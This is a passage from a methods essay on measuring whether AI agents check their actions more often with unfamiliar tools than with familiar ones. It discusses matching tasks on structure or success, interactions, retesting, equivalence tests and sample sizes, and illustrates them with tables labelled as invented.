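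They also tested whether agents encountered the altered part of the environment, and the agents did in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs, depending on the model and task set. A four-cell study should test this too, because an agent that never opens an unfamiliar tool has no chance to be careful with it.

The planning problems that Debnath and colleagues renamed could also fill the grid, because the length of every shortest plan is known. A researcher could split the 40 problems by plan length and compare refusals under the ordinary and new names, but all four cells would contain zero because the model never refused. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured a more demanding form of information gathering and found large differences between models, but their games combined several sources of difficulty and novelty.

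### Fixed structure or equal success

Renaming keeps a task's structure the same, but the agent succeeds less often, so extra checks might be a response to its own errors. A researcher can instead choose novel tasks that the agent completes as often as familiar ones, but those tasks usually have to be structurally easier. Suppose an agent completes 60% of deletion jobs across nine linked tables in SQL, but only 40% with the in-house tool. The researcher might have to cut the job to six tables to raise the tool's success rate to 60%, and with fewer links between tables, the agent has less to check.

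As long as novelty lowers an agent's success, researchers can't choose novel and familiar tasks that match in both structure and success, but they might be able to match both by changing the agent. Singh and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning setting from low to high increased its success in altered environments from 41.5% to 61.9%. In principle, a researcher could use the high setting for novel tasks and the low one for familiar tasks. Success rates would still have differed in this study, because the model succeeded 85.4% of the time in the original environments even at the low setting. The setting might also affect how much the model checks, in which case a difference in checking couldn't be attributed to novelty alone.

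Tasks that aren't renamed copies of each other can also be hard to match in structure. Debnath and colleagues compared several estimates of difficulty with the length of the shortest plan, across three kinds of planning problem. The number of objects had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with plan length. The correlation was 0.93 for an older planning method that estimates how many steps each goal takes, assuming no action undoes another. Two problems with the same number of objects can therefore be poorly matched in difficulty. These figures cover only problems with plans of up to 12 steps, and the planning method needs a formal description of every action, which terminal tasks rarely have.

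Structural measures also predict success poorly. In one test, researchers sent some Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B and the rest to a planner that always succeeded. When they used only the number of objects to divide the problems, the pair solved 64 of 100. When they set the cutoff using 140 of the model's results, the pair solved 86, although some of the gain may have come from sending the planner more problems. To match tasks on success, researchers therefore have to measure how often the agent succeeds.

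### Why success is a risky thing to match on

Novelty affects success, so a novel task that an agent completes 90% of the time may have some offsetting advantage. For example, its instructions may be unusually clear, which leaves the agent with less to ask about. The researcher would then be comparing clearly described novel tasks with ordinary familiar ones, and could miss a real effect of novelty. Or the tool may resemble one the model knows from training, and so be less novel than the researcher thinks.

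An agent's caution also affects its success. In the altered terminal tasks that produce no error, for example, only a check exposes the fault, so an agent that checks more will complete more of them. Matching tasks on success rate would therefore partly match them on caution, which the study is trying to compare. A researcher can reduce this problem by measuring difficulty in separate runs that allow the same small number of checks on every task.

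### When the two comparisons agree or disagree

A study that uses three versions of a job can hold structure constant in one comparison and success constant in another. The results in this table are invented.

| Version of the job | Linked tables | Success | Deletions checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | 9 | 60% | 30% |
| **In-house tool, same structure** | 9 | 40% | 45% |
| **In-house tool, same success** | 6 | 60% | 38% |

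The agent checks more with the in-house tool in both comparisons, by 15 percentage points when structure is fixed and by 8 when success is fixed. The 15 points probably overstate the direct effect of novelty, because they include checks the agent made in response to extra failures. The 8 points may understate it, because the in-house job in that comparison has three fewer tables. If nothing else distorts the results, the direct effect is between 8 and 15 points.

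If the increase appeared only in the nine-table job, the agent was probably responding to failures in that job. But the six-table job might also be too simple to call for many checks, which a six-table SQL job would help to test. If the agent checked that job much less than the nine-table SQL job, the simpler structure could be hiding an effect of novelty.

An increase in checks only in the six-table job would be harder to explain. The agent might have made fewer checks in the nine-table job because, in some runs, it got stuck or gave up before it had much to check. If neither comparison showed an increase, that would be evidence against a direct effect only if the measurements were precise enough to detect one.

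The two comparisons can agree and still share a fault. If the in-house tool has a confusing manual, the agent may check more in both versions, so the study still needs the controls for renamed tools.

### An invented study with four cells

Suppose a researcher chooses easy and hard deletion jobs so that the agent's success rate is the same with SQL as with the in-house tool. The table shows invented results for the share of deletions the agent checks before carrying them out.

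| | Easy (90% success) | Hard (60% success) |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar: SQL** | 10% | 30% |
| **Novel: in-house tool** | 18% | 38% |

Someone who compared only easy SQL jobs with hard in-house jobs would find a gap of 28 percentage points. Difficulty accounts for 20 of those points (30% minus 10%) and novelty for 8 (38% minus 30%), so attributing the whole gap to novelty would make its effect look three and a half times as large as it is.

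The 20 points aren't evidence of excessive caution, because the agent fails four times as often on the hard jobs and the rule for when a check is worthwhile may justify the extra checks. The 8 points are closer to a direct effect of novelty, but they could still include a reaction to surprise and checks that help with later deletions. A disclosed variant would help to identify the reaction to surprise, and the checks that help with later deletions would matter less if the tool appeared only at the last step.

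### When novelty and difficulty interact

The gap divides neatly into 20 and 8 because novelty adds the same number of points to easy and hard jobs. In real results, the effect of novelty might depend on difficulty, which statisticians call an interaction. The next table keeps three cells the same and changes only the share of easy in-house deletions that the agent checks.

| Easy in-house deletions checked | Novelty adds on easy jobs | Novelty adds on hard jobs | Difficulty adds with the in-house tool |
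|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0 points | 8 points | 28 points |
| **18%** | 8 points | 8 points | 20 points |
| **30%** | 20 points | 8 points | 8 points |

The naive gap is still 28 points in every row, so it can't distinguish these cases. In the top row, the agent is more careful with the unfamiliar tool only when the job is also hard. An operator who plans to use the tool for simple jobs shouldn't expect any extra caution. In the bottom row, the unfamiliar tool makes the agent much more careful even on easy jobs, and difficulty then adds little.

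When novelty and difficulty interact, there is no single way to divide the 28 points between them. In the top row, switching to the hard job first adds 20 points, and then switching to the new tool adds 8. Switching to the new tool first adds nothing, and the hard job then adds all 28. A study should therefore report all four cells instead of a single share for novelty.

Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale. In the middle row, novelty adds 8 percentage points to both kinds of job, but it nearly doubles the odds of a check on easy jobs and multiplies them by only about 1.4 on hard ones. So a researcher using a common statistical model based on odds could find an interaction where a comparison of percentages shows none. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results. Percentage points are easier to interpret for an operator who wants to know how many more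 deletions the agent will check.

### Matches that drift apart on retesting

The four-cell example assumes that the researcher knows each job's success rate, but a few runs can give a very poor estimate. Five runs per task, as in the terminal study, can be enough for an average over many tasks, but not for matching tasks one by one. A task with a true success rate of 60% scores exactly four out of five about 26% of the time:

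5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.26

Suppose a researcher has 100 novel tasks, all with a true success rate of 60%, and wants to match them to familiar tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time. If the agent attempts each novel task five times, it will succeed exactly four times on about 26 of them, and those 26 will look like good matches. If the researcher tests them again, their average success rate will fall back to about 60%. This regression to the mean happens because tasks chosen for their high scores tend to have been lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new runs.

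This error tends to exaggerate the effect of novelty, because novel tasks are usually harder. In the four-cell example, a 30-point fall in success goes with a 20-point rise in checking. At that rate, an undetected 20-point difference in success would raise checking by about 13 points, more than the 8-point effect of novelty.

Real agents vary a lot between runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks with everyday and professional software, usually three times each. Claude 4.5 Opus completed 57.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 30.6% all three times.

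The researcher should therefore choose tasks using one set of runs and measure success again in new ones. More runs also reduce chance error. For a task with a true success rate of 60%, the standard error (the typical size of that error) is about 22 percentage points with 5 runs and 7 with 50. The terminal pairs with only small drops in success need the same retest.

### No significant difference is not equality

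New runs don't solve the problem if the researcher uses the wrong test. An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two success rates were equal. With few runs, the result is often not significant, even if the true rates are far apart.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model on tasks that were equally hard by design. They had GPT-OSS-20B find the shortest route to a goal on 300 grids with different sizes and amounts of wall, with ten attempts at each. They then changed the grids in four ways that preserve the length of the shortest route:

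- Reflecting the grid
- Rotating it by 90 degrees
- Exchanging its rows and columns
- Swapping the start and the goal

For each kind of change, they compared the 300 original grids with their 300 altered versions. They looked at how often the model reached the goal and what share of its moves were optimal. None of these eight comparisons was significant, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.95. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the versions were really equal, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

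Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model is robust to these changes. The small estimated effects support this conclusion, but the lack of statistical significance doesn't establish that the versions were equally hard. The study also measured success rather than caution, and a rotated grid may be as familiar to the model as the original.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can behave differently even when its success rates are similar. They gave the model a choice of two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it.

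An equivalence test requires the researcher to show that two rates are close, not assume it. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, for example 5 percentage points. One test must then rule out that the novel task is more than 5 points harder, and another that it is more than 5 points easier. The researcher can do both by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

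| 90% confidence interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| **−6 to +10** | No | No |
| **−2 to +3** | No | Yes |
| **+1 to +4** | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who used only the ordinary test would accept the match in the top row, where the true difference could be as large as 10 points, and reject the match in the bottom row, where the difference is probably too small to matter.

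The margin should depend on how strongly difficulty affects caution. In the four-cell example, a 5-point difference in success would change checking by about 3 points, so it couldn't explain most of an 8-point effect. A 15-point margin would be too wide, because it could allow a difference in success large enough to change checking by 10 points.

If the true success rates are equal, a study needs about 620 independent runs per cell at 90% success, or about 1,650 at 60%, to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. With a 10-point margin, it needs about 155 or 410. Arghal and colleagues had 3,000 runs of the original grids, so their data might support an equivalence test with a fairly narrow margin.

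### Successful and failed runs of the same task

A researcher can also compare runs of one model on one task. In his main analysis, Lee used cases in which a model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. Because the model and task are the same, differences in the model's ability or in the task's structure or novelty can't explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

Of the 2,286 combinations of model and task with three runs, 515 had mixed results, and Lee could analyze 488 of those 515. For each task, he identified the tools that most of the successful runs by other model families had used. He then scored each run from 0 to 1 by how closely its tools matched that set, which measures tool choice rather than caution. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.077.

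Lee concludes that straying from the usual tools causes failure. The comparison can't establish this, because an agent may also try unusual tools after something has gone wrong. He acknowledges that some other feature of a run could affect both which tools the agent uses and whether it succeeds, and he proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back toward the usual tools.

His argument that the runs drift apart gradually also relies partly on nonsignificant results. The gap was 0.012 halfway through the runs, which was not significant (p = 0.09), and 0.015 at three-quarters, which was just significant (p = 0.043). These estimates are almost the same, so the difference in significance doesn't show that a gap opened between the two points. The change was clearer by the end, when the gap was 0.039.

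The same design could show how checking differs between successful and failed runs. Suppose an agent checks 20% of its deletions in successful runs of a job and 50% in failed ones, because errors lead it to check more. If these rates hold for other jobs, and every run has the same number of deletions, the agent will check 23% of deletions on a job with 90% success and 32% on one with 60% success. The larger share of failed runs would add 9 percentage points of checking even if the two jobs were equally novel.

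Comparing only successful runs across the familiar and novel tools to remove this effect could bias the comparison. Success with the novel tool may depend on checking, so the successful runs could be those in which the agent happened to be careful. The analysis of mixed results also excludes tasks that a model always completed (12.5% of the Toolathlon combinations) or always failed (65.0%), so its results may not apply to very easy or very hard tasks.

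### How many decisions the study needs

The number of deletions a study needs depends on its question. In the four-cell example, about 550 independent deletions per cell give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 38% on hard jobs at the usual 5% significance level.

| Question | Independent deletions per cell |
|---|---|
| **Does novelty add 8 points on average, over easy and hard jobs?** | About 210 |
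| **Does novelty add 8 points on hard jobs?** | About 550 |
| **Does novelty add 8 points more on hard jobs than on easy ones?** | About 770 |

(The last row uses the version of the example in which novelty adds nothing on easy jobs.)

However, deletions in the same job are rarely independent, since an agent that checks one may be in the habit of checking all of them. Other agent behavior also clusters. Lee found that after a call to a tool outside the usual set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Singh and colleagues found that after GPT-5.4-mini retried a failed method, it retried again half the time, although most of its runs contained no retry.

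To allow for clustering, the researcher multiplies the required number of deletions by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of deletions in each job, and r is how similar the agent's decisions are within a job, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each job has 10 deletions and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The researcher then needs about 1,045 deletions per cell instead of 550, or about 105 jobs.

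Longer jobs don't help much. With 50 deletions per job and the same r, the multiplier is 5.9, so the study needs about 3,245 deletions in 65 jobs. That is 40 fewer jobs but more than three times as many deletions. Running one job many times is similarly limited, because the runs share whatever is peculiar to that job. A study with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more kinds of job.
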